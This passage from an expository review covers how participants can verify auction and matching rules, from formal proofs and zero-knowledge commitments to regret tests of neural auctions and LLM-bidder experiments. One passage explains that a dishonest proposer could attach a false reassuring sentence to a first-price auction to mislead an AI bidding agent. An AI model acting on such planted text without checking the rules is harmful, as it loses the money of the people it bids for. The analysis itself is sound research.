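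Researchers also use Lean to check software. Garg cites a project that uses AI provers to help verify cryptographic code. *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean* (2025) proves the maximum an attacker can extract from certain smart contracts, which are programs that move money automatically on a blockchain.

These projects verified known results and hand-designed rules, not mechanisms that a computer had produced for one occasion. Proving a property of a small computed table, though, may take little more than arithmetic. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) shows how this could work for a trading card game. An untrusted program proposes an equilibrium, and Lean confirms, using exact fractions, that no response beats it. Lean does the arithmetic in compiled code for speed, so users must trust that code as well as Lean's kernel.

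A designer could check a solver's table in the same way. Exact fractions would expose rounding errors like the one in the divorcing couple's lottery, but they would not shrink a table with a billion rows.

### Proving that hidden rules were followed

An operator can still break the rules even when there is a proof about them. Publishing the rules makes some violations visible, but it may also reveal the designer's secrets. Goethe once tried to keep such a secret by giving his lawyer his minimum price for the right to publish a poem, but the lawyer told the publisher the price.

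In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Ran Canetti, Amos Fiat and Yannai Gonczarowski replace the lawyer with cryptography. The designer first sends a commitment, which fixes the rules without revealing them, and proves that the rules are truthful and individually rational. The participants then report their types, and the designer announces the outcome and proves that the committed rules produce it. Both proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal only that the claim is true.

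Here is the simplest case, with small numbers. A seller commits to a price of 6, which is 110 in binary. For each digit, the seller chooses a secret exponent and raises a base to that power, using 3 if the digit is 1 and 2 if the digit is 0. The seller then divides each result by 23 and sends the remainder.

| Digit | Secret exponent | Power | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3⁴ = 81 | 12 |
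| 1 | 5 | 3⁵ = 243 | 13 |
| 0 | 5 | 2⁵ = 32 | 9 |

The buyer cannot tell which digits these numbers stand for, because each could come from a power of either 2 or 3. For example, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 also leaves a remainder of 12. The seller can later reveal the price by disclosing the exponents.

With numbers this small, the seller could cheat by claiming that the 12 came from 2¹⁰ and so stood for a 0. The real protocol uses very large prime numbers and assumes that finding a second exponent would take far too long. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer or a better algorithm would break the protocol, and designers would then need to base it on a different mathematical problem.

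Now suppose the buyer reports a value of 4. The seller must prove that the price is at least 5, or 101 in binary, without revealing the price. This is true if the first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. The seller proves that it knows an exponent of 3 that gives the first number, and an exponent that gives at least one of the other two numbers, without revealing which of those two. The buyer learns only that the price is 5, 6 or 7.

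The same method can prove an incentive property. Suppose a seller charges s₁ for a 50% chance of the item and a further s₂ for the remaining 50%. A buyer who reports a value of *v* gets nothing if *v*/2 is below s₁. Otherwise, they get the 50% chance if *v*/2 is below s₂ and the whole item if it is not. If s₁ is 5 and s₂ is 2, a buyer with value 8 gets nothing by reporting honestly, but can gain 1 by reporting 10 and buying the item for 7. Canetti and colleagues show that these rules are truthful exactly when s₁ is no higher than s₂. The seller can prove that this condition holds by comparing the prices' hidden binary digits, without disclosing either price.

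A more general protocol provably works for any mechanism and any property the designer can prove. The simple examples need so little computation that a smartwatch could run them. Participants have to trust their own software, as they trust a web browser to encrypt their messages.

When the rules are secret, it matters which proof the participants ask for. The arbitrator who burned the couple's painting to collect higher fees could truthfully prove that the rules were strategyproof and individually rational. But if the couple could not see the rules, they would not learn from this proof that the arbitrator expected to take their entire gain.

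### What a valid proof leaves out

A proof covers only what its formal model includes. Most proofs of truthfulness assume that a participant cares only about its own outcome and payment. If Ben is Ana's business rival, he may enjoy raising her costs. He can make her pay 2 more by bidding 9 for the painting instead of 7, and he still pays nothing.

Strategyproofness also covers only one participant acting alone, so it does not rule out collusion. Ana could pay Ben 1 not to bid, which would lower the price from 7 to 4. She would then gain 5 instead of 3, and Ben would gain 1 instead of nothing.

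False identities can be even more damaging. In the VCG sale of Sally's fruit, Al values the apple at $2, the orange alone at nothing, and both fruits together at $12. Bill values the orange at $9. If everyone is honest, Al wins both fruits and pays $9. But Bill can win both by bidding $12 for the orange under his own name and $12 for the apple under a false one. He pays nothing for the orange, because the others would get $12 of reported value with or without his bid for it. He pays $2 for the apple, which Al would otherwise have received. Sally earns $2 instead of $9, although the proof that VCG is truthful remains valid.

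By itself, cryptography can prove that the price follows from the reports, but not that each report came from a different person. Bai and colleagues mention resistance to collusion and to false names as further properties that a participant might want to check, but they do not prove either.

The program that runs may also differ from the one in the proof. *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026) verifies a matching procedure in Lean, but its definitions use exact real numbers and cannot run as a program. Separate Python versions run the procedure, and the Lean proof does not cover them. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026), on advertising auctions, clearly states what its Lean proofs omit, including the convergence of a standard method that its algorithm uses.

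Auctions with several rounds are harder to verify because bidders can react to each other and make threats. The 2015 draft of *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* names ascending auctions as a challenge for this reason. The difficulty matters because an ascending auction can remove the auctioneer's incentive to invent bids.

People may also ignore a correct proof. Barthe and colleagues cite interviews with parents in Denver and New Orleans, where officials had told them to list schools in their true order of preference. Few trusted the advice, and many followed strategies based on mistaken ideas of how the system worked. A software agent can be programmed to act on a checker's result, but its developers must first decide which checker, definitions and assumptions it should accept.

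## What can be checked when the rules cannot be read?

Participants get a proof only if the designer is able and willing to write one. Some operators keep their rules private and prove nothing about them. Others hand over a trained neural network, which anyone can run but which can't be read as a set of rules. Participants can still learn something about either kind of mechanism by watching or testing it.

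### Watching a black box

*Passive Verification of the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms in Open Environments* (Kang and Parkes, 2006) proposes placing a trusted program, the passive verifier, between the participants and the mechanism. The verifier passes the participants' reports to the mechanism and receives the outcome and payments. If these contradict strategyproofness, it vetoes the outcome before anybody trades or pays.

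The verifier never sees the rules, but it knows that a strategyproof mechanism offers each participant a menu that depends only on the others' reports. Every sale reveals one entry on a menu. Suppose a participant who reports values *v* receives outcome *a* at price p(a). The verifier looks up earlier cases in which the other participants made the same reports, and checks that:

- if anyone reported *v* before, they received the same outcome;
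- if anyone received *a* before, they paid the same price;
- if *a* is new, p(a) ≥ p(b) + v′(a) − v′(b) for every earlier report v′ that led to an outcome *b*, since otherwise that earlier participant would have preferred *a*;
- if *v* is new, p(a) ≤ p(b) + v(a) − v(b) for every outcome *b* on record, since otherwise this participant would prefer *b*.

In an example from the paper, two bidders compete for two identical units. The table shows four sales in which a bidder faced a rival who valued one unit at 4 and two at 9.

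| Sale | Value of one unit | Value of two units | Bidder receives | Bidder pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | nothing | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | one unit | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | one unit | 5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 10 | two units | 10 |

The first three sales are consistent with one menu, on which a single unit costs 5. In the fourth, the bidder gains nothing by paying 10 for two units worth 10, but would gain 0.5 from one unit at 5. The most that two units can cost this bidder is therefore 5 + 10 − 5.5 = 9.5, and the verifier rejects the mechanism. (The paper prints this ceiling as 9, but its own formula gives 9.5.)

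The price can also be too low. Suppose the bidder in the fourth sale had instead valued one unit at 7 and two at 9, and had bought both for 8. The bidder in the second sale, who gained nothing by buying one unit for 5, could then have gained 1 by making the same report. The second sale therefore sets a minimum price of 5 + 9 − 5 = 9 for two units. In the original example, the VCG price for two units is 9, which satisfies both limits.

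Kang and Parkes proved that these checks never reject a strategyproof mechanism. They also proved that the checks eventually reject every other mechanism, even if participants lie, provided that every possible combination of reports eventually occurs. The proofs assume that there are finitely many types and outcomes, and that the rules are fixed and don't use lotteries. The mechanism must also be anonymous, meaning that it ignores who the participants are, so the verifier can pool what it learns from different participants.

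### Promises before the record is complete

The verifier needs a separate record for each combination of the others' reports. With *n* participants, *d* types each and *m* outcomes, this can require on the order of mdⁿ⁻¹ entries. If the mechanism comes with a declaration that only *w* of the reports affect a participant's price, the number falls to about mdʷ. In a second-price auction with four bidders and ten possible values, for example, only the highest rival bid matters, so the verifier needs 10 records instead of 1,000. Each record also fills up faster because more sales contribute to it.

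In simulations, the verifier rejected first-price auctions of several identical items within about 600 sales on average. It was harder to catch a mechanism that combined VCG payments with a fast, approximate way of choosing winners, a combination that gives bidders a reason to lie. The basic verifier needed more than 2,000 sales in the slowest setting, and a simpler checker that looked only for changes in price would never have caught the mechanism. A verifier that required that no bidder prefer another's bundle and payment rejected it almost at once, but this requirement also excludes any strategyproof mechanism that doesn't meet it.

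Few mechanisms will run often enough to complete the record, so Kang and Parkes asked what the verifier can guarantee before then. If the record already contains a participant's true type together with the others' current reports, honesty is that participant's best choice, even if the mechanism later turns out not to be strategyproof. If it contains only the others' reports, honesty gives the participant the best worst-case result. For example, the record before the fourth sale showed that one unit cost 5 against this rival, so a bidder who honestly reported 5.5 and 10 would gain at least 0.5 from any outcome that passed verification.

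Both promises apply only if the verifier lets the outcome stand. Participants also rarely know what the others will report, so the verifier would have to publish the combinations of reports it has covered.

Kang and Parkes had frequent, small decisions in mind, such as dinner reservations or minute-by-minute sales of computing time, for which cryptographic proofs might not be worthwhile. A mechanism that runs only once has no earlier runs to check. *Open Mechanism Design* (Kang, 2008) describes an alternative in which operators publish their prices in a prescribed form and the platform checks them before accepting any bids. The rules can then change over time, but the operator has to reveal them.

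### What a low average can hide

A participant who has a copy of a trained network can test it before bidding, with as many imaginary bids as they like. RegretNet, which learns an auction by penalising profitable lies, comes with one such measurement, its average regret. But different ways of measuring how much an auction rewards lying can give very different results.

Consider a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. If bidders were honest, lying would pay as follows:

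| Measure | Gain from lying |
|---|---|
| Average over all types, if the liar knows the rival's bid | 1/6 |
| Average over the rival's types, for the type that gains most | 1/4 |
| Largest gain in any single case | almost 1 |

The middle figure is for a bidder with value 1 who bids 0.5, wins half the time and gains 0.5 when she wins. The last is for the same bidder against a rival who bids almost nothing. Average regret, the first measure, is the least informative about a particular participant's position.

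Random tests can also miss rare cases. If a participant gains by lying in one profile out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 random profiles has about a 90% chance of including no such profile. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 300,000 profiles.

Even when a test includes the right profile, the usual step-by-step search may stop short of the most profitable lie. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found large errors of this kind in published networks. Its method first works out how much a bidder could gain by misreporting the value of a single item, then combines these single-item lies into starting points for the usual search. The table gives the results for three bidders and ten items.

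| Network | Average regret, original test | Average regret, improved search | Revenue from honest bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer appeared to earn about 12% more than RegretNet, but its bidders could gain about 70 times as much from lying as the original test suggested. That test started from one false report per profile, while RegretNet's used 1,000. For ALGnet, the original estimate of the gain from lying was lower than what bidders could gain by misreporting their value for one item, so the search must have missed better lies.

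The improved search is also much faster. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, it took 1.2 hours to reach a result that took the ordinary search 217. But any search gives only a lower limit on regret. Finding a profitable lie proves that the auction rewards lying, but a search can miss one that exists.

### Certifying one set of bids at a time

An upper limit on regret requires a method that accounts for every possible lie. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, borrowed one from research on image classifiers, which tries to prove that no small change to a picture will alter its label. They fix everyone's true values and let one bidder's report vary. An integer program finds the report that gives this bidder the highest payoff. Subtracting the payoff from honest reporting gives the bidder's exact regret for those values, up to small numerical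 errors.

This works because the network consists mostly of simple units that output max(0, *y*), where *y* is a weighted sum of their inputs. If *y* always lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the program can describe the unit's output *x* with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ y, x ≤ uδ, x ≤ y − l(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, these conditions force *x* to equal *y*, and if δ is 0, they force *x* to be 0. The solver can therefore follow every path through the network.

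Other parts of RegretNet did not fit into such a program. Its allocation layer uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities, so Curry and colleagues replaced it with a layer made of straight-line pieces. RegretNet computes each payment as a fraction of the reported value of what the bidder wins, and multiplying these two unknowns makes the program much harder to solve. They either accepted the harder program or had the network output payments directly, with a penalty for overcharging. With the second approach, bidders paid more than their winnings were worth in about 5% of cases, though never by more than 0.0083. Training also favoured units that are always on or always off, since these need no δ.

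With two bidders and two items, average certified regret was between 0.011 and 0.017, depending on the network and the bidder. The ordinary search had found only 53% to 68% of this regret. Most profiles had low regret, but a few had regret of about 0.1, in a setting where a bidder can gain at most 2. Some networks for one bidder and two items earned as much as 0.593, although the best strategyproof auction earns 0.55. They could exceed 0.55 only because their revenue was calculated assuming honest bids, even though the bidder could sometimes gain by lying.

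Each certificate covers every lie one bidder could tell, but only at one profile. A bidder usually doesn't know the others' values in advance, so they can't tell which certificate they need. Certifying many profiles is slow. With three bidders and three items, one certificate took 72 seconds on average on a desktop computer. At that rate, it would take about 250 days per bidder to certify the 300,000 profiles needed for a good chance of finding a failure that occurs at one profile in 100,000.

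### Checking every possible bid

For small enough networks, a solver can let all the bids vary at once. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, did this for single-item auctions. In their setting, an auction without lotteries is strategyproof if a winner who raises their bid still wins, and every winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. The network therefore only needs to choose the winner, and the price follows from that choice.

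For each bidder *i* and each possible other result *j* (another winner or no sale), the solver maximises

b′ᵢ − bᵢ

over all the bids, subject to *i* winning with bᵢ and *j* happening when *i* bids the higher amount b′ᵢ instead. Under a rule that lets Ana win if she bids between 3 and 5 or above 8, the answer would be 5, because she can win at 3 and lose at 8. If the answer is zero or no such bids exist for every *i* and *j*, nobody can lose by raising a winning bid.

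When the check fails, the solver returns the bids that caused the failure, and the designer can train the network further on them. If this doesn't help, another program can repair the price after the bids arrive by finding the highest bid at which the apparent winner would still have lost. This program covers the whole range of bids, whereas the correction in Liu, Guo and Conitzer's language-model experiments could miss a narrow gap.

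Guo and colleagues tested auctions with two to five bidders whose values were correlated. They trained each network to imitate a rule that gives the item to the bidder expected to add the most revenue. That rule usually rewards lying, but its revenue is an upper limit on what any strategyproof auction of this kind can earn. Most of the networks passed the check because they had only two layers of 20 units, too few to copy the rule's small irregularities. Average revenue was 0.26% below the limit with two bidders and 0.87% below it with five. A version of RegretNet that the researchers made fully strategyproof earned 2.7% less than the limit with two bidders.

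The guarantee costs little revenue here, but the method covers only single items and some sales of identical units. Guo and colleagues suggest checking other rules by training a small network to imitate them. The check would apply only to the imitation, so participants could rely on the check only if the operator ran the imitation instead of the original. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) still consider larger networks difficult to certify, because strategyproofness has to hold for every type in a continuous range.

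### Estimating the gain from samples

If nobody can check every case, an analyst can estimate the gain from lying and bound the error in that estimate. In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) estimate γ, the most that any participant, whatever their type, can gain on average by lying while the others are honest. In the first-price auction above, γ is 1/4. Their method needs only samples of the other participants' types and a way to calculate payoffs.

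For each participant *i*, the analyst draws *N* samples θ₋ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ of the others' types and computes

γ̂ᵢ = max over θᵢ and *r* of (1/N) Σⱼ [Uᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾; θᵢ) − Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾; θᵢ)].

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true γ is no more than the largest of these estimates plus an error term. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, that term is

2√((2D/N) ln(eN/D)) + 2√(ln(2n/δ)/(2N)),

where D is the pseudodimension, which measures how flexible the payoff functions are. With two participants, D = 2 and δ = 0.05, the error is about 0.053 for 100,000 samples and 0.018 for a million.

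The analyst can try only finitely many types and lies, and a coarse grid may miss the most profitable lies. Suppose a bidder values an item at 1 in a first-price auction, and the sampled rival bids all lie between 0.775 and 0.85. Bidding just above 0.85 would gain almost 0.15. An analyst who tries bids in steps of 0.25 finds no gain, because bids of 0.75 or less always lose and a bid of 1 leaves no profit. Balcan and colleagues show how fine the grid must be for several common auctions. The more closely bunched the points where payoffs jump, the finer the grid must be.

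A 95% confidence level means that at most 5% of random sets of samples would produce a limit that is too low, not that 95% of participants have no reason to lie. When the limit is correct, it covers every type a participant might have, including rare ones, but it averages over the others' types. A participant who learns that a rare combination of those types has occurred may therefore gain far more than γ by lying. Balcan and colleagues do not estimate worst-case gains, because these cannot be determined from samples of a distribution.

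The guarantee also assumes that participants' types are independent and that the samples come from the people who will take part. An operator who supplies the samples can therefore influence the result.

### Looking inside the network

In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what a trained network represents internally. The network was CITransNet, which runs auctions using public information about the bidders and items as well as the bids. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break CITransNet's internal activity down into 512 features, at most 32 of which were active for any bidder and item. A language model then described each feature, and in a separate session the same model predicted from the description when the feature would be active. When it predicted that a feature would be active, it was right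 about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also strengthened and weakened each feature. For 165 of the 512 features, an outcome such as revenue or a bidder's payoff moved steadily in the predicted direction. Strengthening 26 of these features significantly increased regret, and strengthening 17 reduced it. Doubling one feature linked to bidders' payoffs raised average regret by 0.033.

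This can help a designer find the part of a network that encourages lying, but it gives participants no guarantee. Kong and colleagues measured regret by searching for lies, and that search can miss the most profitable ones. A feature that matters only in rare auctions may also never become active in the tests.

### Rules that change when the stakes are high

A dishonest operator could exploit these limits. Suppose an auction follows the second-price rule unless the highest rival bid exceeds 1,000, in which case it charges winners their own bids. A bidder offers 5,000 against a rival's 3,000 and pays 5,000. A passive verifier that has never seen a rival bid of 3,000 has no earlier price to compare, so it accepts the sale. It can reject the mechanism when somebody else beats a bid of 3,000 and pays a different price, but by then the first winner has overpaid by 2,000.

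The table compares how the methods would deal with an exception of this kind.

| Method | What the checker needs | What a clean result establishes | Effect on the hidden exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive verifier | all reports, outcomes and payments | no contradiction so far | catches it only after someone has overpaid |
| Search for lies | the network and test profiles | this search found no profitable lie | finds it only if the tests include such bids |
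| Estimate from samples | samples and a way to compute payoffs | a limit on the average gain, with stated confidence | may average it away |
| Certified regret | the network and one full profile | the exact gain at that profile | finds it at profiles with such bids |
| Check of all bids | a small single-item network | no profitable lie at any profile | removes it, because the price follows from the checked choice of winner |
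| Internal audit | the network and test auctions | no guarantee | may miss it if the tests don't trigger it |

The statistical guarantee also weakens as stakes grow, because its error term is proportional to the largest possible payoff. An error of 0.018 when payoffs are at most 1 becomes 18,000 when they can reach a million. A few very large sales can therefore make the guarantee useless for the many small ones.

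Who bears the burden of checking depends on the method. With a passive verifier, the earliest participants bear the risk, and later ones benefit from the record. Searches and certificates take computing time. A designer could do this work once on everyone's behalf, but participants who don't trust the designer would have to repeat it or pay someone independent to do it. Checking all bids puts more of the burden on the designer, who has to keep the network small.

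Every test of a network also assumes that the operator will use the same network in the real auction. An operator could submit a network that passes and then switch to another for a large sale. To prevent this, the operator could commit to the network cryptographically before the inspection and later prove that the same network produced the outcome.

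## Can a mechanism be made easy to check?

Proofs and tests help participants check existing rules. A designer can also choose rules, or a way of running them, that leave participants less to check.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, defined a class of mechanisms with this aim. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if each participant has a strategy that passes the following test. At every point where the participant could first depart from the strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing:

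min Vᵢ(sᵢ, t₋ᵢ) ≥ max Vᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ).

Here sᵢ is the strategy, tᵢ is any departure from it, and the minimum and maximum each range over everything the others might still do. Ordinary strategyproofness is weaker, because it compares sᵢ with tᵢ only when the others do the same thing in both cases.

### One auction, run in two ways

Ana, Ben and Cleo again value the painting at 10, 7 and 4. Suppose Ana considers bidding 11 instead of 10 in a sealed second-price auction. If she bids 10, at worst she loses and gains 0. If she bids 11, at best nobody else offers anything, so she gets the painting free and gains 10. The auction therefore fails Li's test. Bidding 11 never beats bidding 10 against the same rival bids, but Ana can see this only by going through the rival bids case by case.

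Suppose the price in an ascending auction has reached 5. If Ana stays and plans to leave at 10, the worst she can get is 0, and leaving now gives her exactly 0. Once the price is above 10, leaving gives her 0 and staying can't give her more. Her strategy therefore passes the test at every price. Ben's and Cleo's strategies pass for the same reason, so Cleo leaves at 4, Ben leaves at 7, and Ana pays 7, as in the sealed auction.

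Li proved that a strategy passes exactly when a participant can recognise it as best without such case-by-case reasoning. Such a participant knows which results each course of action might bring, but not which result of one corresponds to which result of another.

A second theorem shows that obviously strategyproof mechanisms can produce exactly the outcomes that a designer can achieve when its promises to each participant cover only what that participant can observe. In the ascending auction, Ana needs to know that she can leave without paying and that she will pay the current price if she wins. If the auctioneer invents a rival, she may pay more than 7, but staying until 10 is still her best strategy. In the sealed auction, she should bid less than 10 if she expects the auctioneer to invent a bid just below hers.

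The definition does not cover every kind of difficulty. Li points out that a multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy, which is to give the right answers. A proposer could likewise make the choices in a mechanism very hard to interpret and still meet the definition.

### Li's experiment

Li compared both kinds of mechanism in a laboratory at Ohio State University with 144 people in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of either a sealed or an ascending auction for a money prize worth between $10 and $130 to each bidder.

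The groups then played ten rounds of a less familiar version. The highest bidder won only if their bid exceeded the second-highest by more than X, a random amount between $0 and $3, and paid the second-highest bid plus X. In the ascending auction, the price rose by a further X after the last rival left.

Finally, each group divided four prizes among its members in a fixed order of priority. Members submitted rankings of the prizes in the sealed version and took turns picking a prize in the obviously strategyproof version.

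| Task | Rounds | Sealed bids or rankings | Obviously strategyproof version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, average price error | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with X, average price error | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prizes, games with a wrong outcome | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The price error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. These errors are large compared with the profit of about $4 that a winner would expect against truthful rivals. Li later repeated the prize task with 404 people, who played a single round for prizes of up to $15. The outcome was wrong in 40% of games when players submitted rankings and 8% when they took turns.

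The auction with X suggests that the advantage does not depend on familiarity with the auction, although people had just practised the standard version. It is less clear that Li's definition identifies the cause. *Obviousness around the clock* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) replicated the auction experiment and tested the features of an ascending auction separately. According to the summary in *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), people bid better when they saw a rising price and when they learned that rivals had left. Making the decisions one at a time had no significant further effect.

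### Describing the same rules as a menu

If presentation matters this much, a designer may keep the mechanism and change only its description. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) proposes explaining a mechanism to one participant at a time in two steps. The first step uses only the others' reports to work out the participant's menu. The second gives the participant their favourite option on that menu, which shows them that truthful reporting is safe.

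Some familiar procedures already have this form. When people choose prizes in order of priority, each person's menu is whatever the earlier ones left.

Top trading cycles, a procedure for swapping items, needs a small change to its description. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite remaining item, and whenever the pointing forms a closed loop, the people in it trade and leave. The order in which loops trade does not affect the result, so the description for Mia can begin with every trade that does not involve her. The items that remain are her menu.

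Deferred acceptance, which many cities use to assign school places, is harder to describe this way. Each applicant first applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and school would both prefer each other to what they got.

In an example adapted from the paper, three schools have one place each. Tom prefers North to South, Zoe prefers South to North, and both like West least. North ranks Zoe first, then Mia, then Tom. South ranks Tom first, then Mia, then Zoe.

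Without Mia, Tom would get North and Zoe would get South. North is not open to Mia, even though both schools rank her above the applicant they would have. If she applies to North, it drops Tom, who applies to South. South then drops Zoe, who applies to North, and North drops Mia.

Gonczarowski and colleagues found that an applicant's correct menu comes from leaving her out and running the procedure in the other direction, with the schools making the offers. Without Mia, North offers its place to Zoe and South to Tom, and both accept because they have no better offer. Mia's menu contains every school that, in this imaginary run, ends up with nobody or with an applicant it ranks below her, which here is only West.

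This description makes it clear that honesty is safe, but not that the outcome is the same as under the usual procedure. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that no small change to the usual procedure would make both facts clear. Any version that reads applicants' lists from the top, includes the menu step and calculates everyone's place must store an amount of information that grows with the square of the number of applicants. With 1,000 applicants and 1,000 schools, that is roughly a million entries, compared with about a thousand for the usual procedure.

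Menus also make it harder to see that the results are compatible. Mia cannot tell from her own menu why nobody else will get the same place. GemNet has to prevent the same kind of conflict, in which Squirrel and Panda both choose the acorn.

The evidence from people is mixed. In a companion experiment that Gonczarowski and colleagues describe, people found the menu description of deferred acceptance harder than the usual one, and understood its strategyproofness about equally well from either. They understood it much better from a short menu description that left out how to calculate the menu. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a menu description had no reliable effect on people's bids in second-price auctions.

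The short version worked by relying on people to take the main fact on trust. It can explain a guarantee that somebody has already verified, but participants can't use it to verify one themselves.

### Language models as bidders

Shah and colleagues tested five language models in seven auction formats and compared them with people. The human figures are approximate because the researchers reconstructed them from averages in published experiments. For the five formats in which bidders knew their own values, the table gives the average distance between actual and theoretically best bids, as a percentage of the average best bid. Dashes mark cases with fewer than 30 usable bids.

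| Format | People | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, sealed | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, sealed, independent values | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, sealed, related values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 53.1 |
| Ascending, exits visible, related values | 3.5 | – | – | 0.8 | 5.7 | – |
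| Ascending, exits hidden, related values | 5.8 | – | 1.3 | 0.5 | – | – |

Roughly the same formats were hard for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as for people. In eight of the ten pairs of formats in the table, the same format was harder for both GPT-4o and people. The direction of the errors often differed, though. In second-price auctions, people mostly bid too much, while GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid too little.

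The ranking does not hold for very weak and very strong bidders. Llama did worse in second-price auctions than in first-price ones. GPT-5-mini made too few errors for a ranking. In the ascending auctions, it stated the best strategy but did not go through the prices one by one.

Zhu and colleagues looked more closely at how to improve play, and chose older models because they still make mistakes (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B). Three copies of a model bid against each other, with values between $0 and $49. Bids averaged $2.67 below value in sealed second-price auctions and about $0.50 below in ascending auctions. Gemma's shortfall fell the most, from $5.30 to $0.30, and Gemini's the least, from $1.60 to $1.20. Because the two formats have the same payment rule, this is better evidence that presentation matters than CoopEval's comparison of contracts with reputation,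 which also changed the incentives.

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed format and added different instructions.

| Added text | Average bid error without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of what happens if the bid wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| A statement that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| A menu description, with a "price to win" set by the other bids | $3.20 | $3.55 |
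| A request to think about what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |

The change for the menu description was not statistically significant. The two improvements were significant as planned comparisons but narrowly missed the usual threshold after the researchers corrected for all 20 texts they tried.

In deferred acceptance, agents ranked 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. This rate fell to 0.2% when the instructions explained that a rejection only passes an application on to the next choice, and rose to 7.8% when the instructions were to think one rejection ahead.

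The successful texts state much of the answer, so they help only if they are true. A dishonest proposer could attach the same reassuring sentence to a first-price auction. An agent that followed it without reading the payment rule would bid its full value and gain nothing if it won.

### Understanding or familiarity?

An agent may bid well because it has worked out the incentives or because it recognises the auction. Zhu and colleagues asked agents to write a short plan before each bid, which helps to distinguish between these explanations.

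With three bidders and uniformly distributed values, the best bid is two-thirds of the bidder's value in a first-price auction, the full value in a second-price auction and twice the value in a third-price auction. GPT-4o seems to have followed the same habit in all three. It planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, and its average bid was between 82% and 88% of its value in each type.

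More capable models did much better under the standard description. The error averaged only $0.03 across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and many of their plans contained a formal argument for truthful bidding. But when the researchers described the same second-price auction as a menu, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it had correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction instead of a second-price one. That bid, two-thirds of the bidder's value, would be about $8.20 too low on average, so this mistake explains most of the error. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

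A description designed to make honesty obvious had the opposite effect because it did not resemble the standard one, so some of the good play depended on familiar wording.

In the ascending auction, agents could bid well without explaining why. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku left the auction within $0.27 of its value when its plan included the rule "stay while the price is below my value", and within $0.43 when it did not. This suggests that the format itself helps agents bid well. However, both studies used auctions common in textbooks, so they do not show how well agents would handle a mechanism computed for one occasion.

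### What simplicity rules out

Some desirable outcomes are impossible for any obviously strategyproof mechanism. Li proved this for top trading cycles with three or more participants. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each own an item, and Ana is the first to make a choice that matters. She likes Ben's item best, then Cleo's, then her own. If she honestly asks for Ben's, the worst result is that Ben and Cleo swap and she keeps her own. If she asks for Cleo's, the best result is that Cleo wants hers and they trade. Ana prefers Cleo's item to her own, so the worst result of honesty is worse than the best result of lying, which obvious strategyproofness doesn't allow. The same argument applies to Ben and Cleo, so none of the three can be the first to make a choice that matters.

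Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that stable matching cannot, in general, be made obviously strategy-proof. It can be for some special priority orders, and Zhu and colleagues used one of these orders to test a version of deferred acceptance that asks applicants one question at a time.

Small details can decide whether a simple mechanism exists. In *New Constructions of Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues (2023) studied a buyer who wants the cheapest route through a network whose links have different owners. If there are two routes, one of which is a single link, and each link has two possible costs, an obviously strategyproof mechanism can always find the cheaper route.

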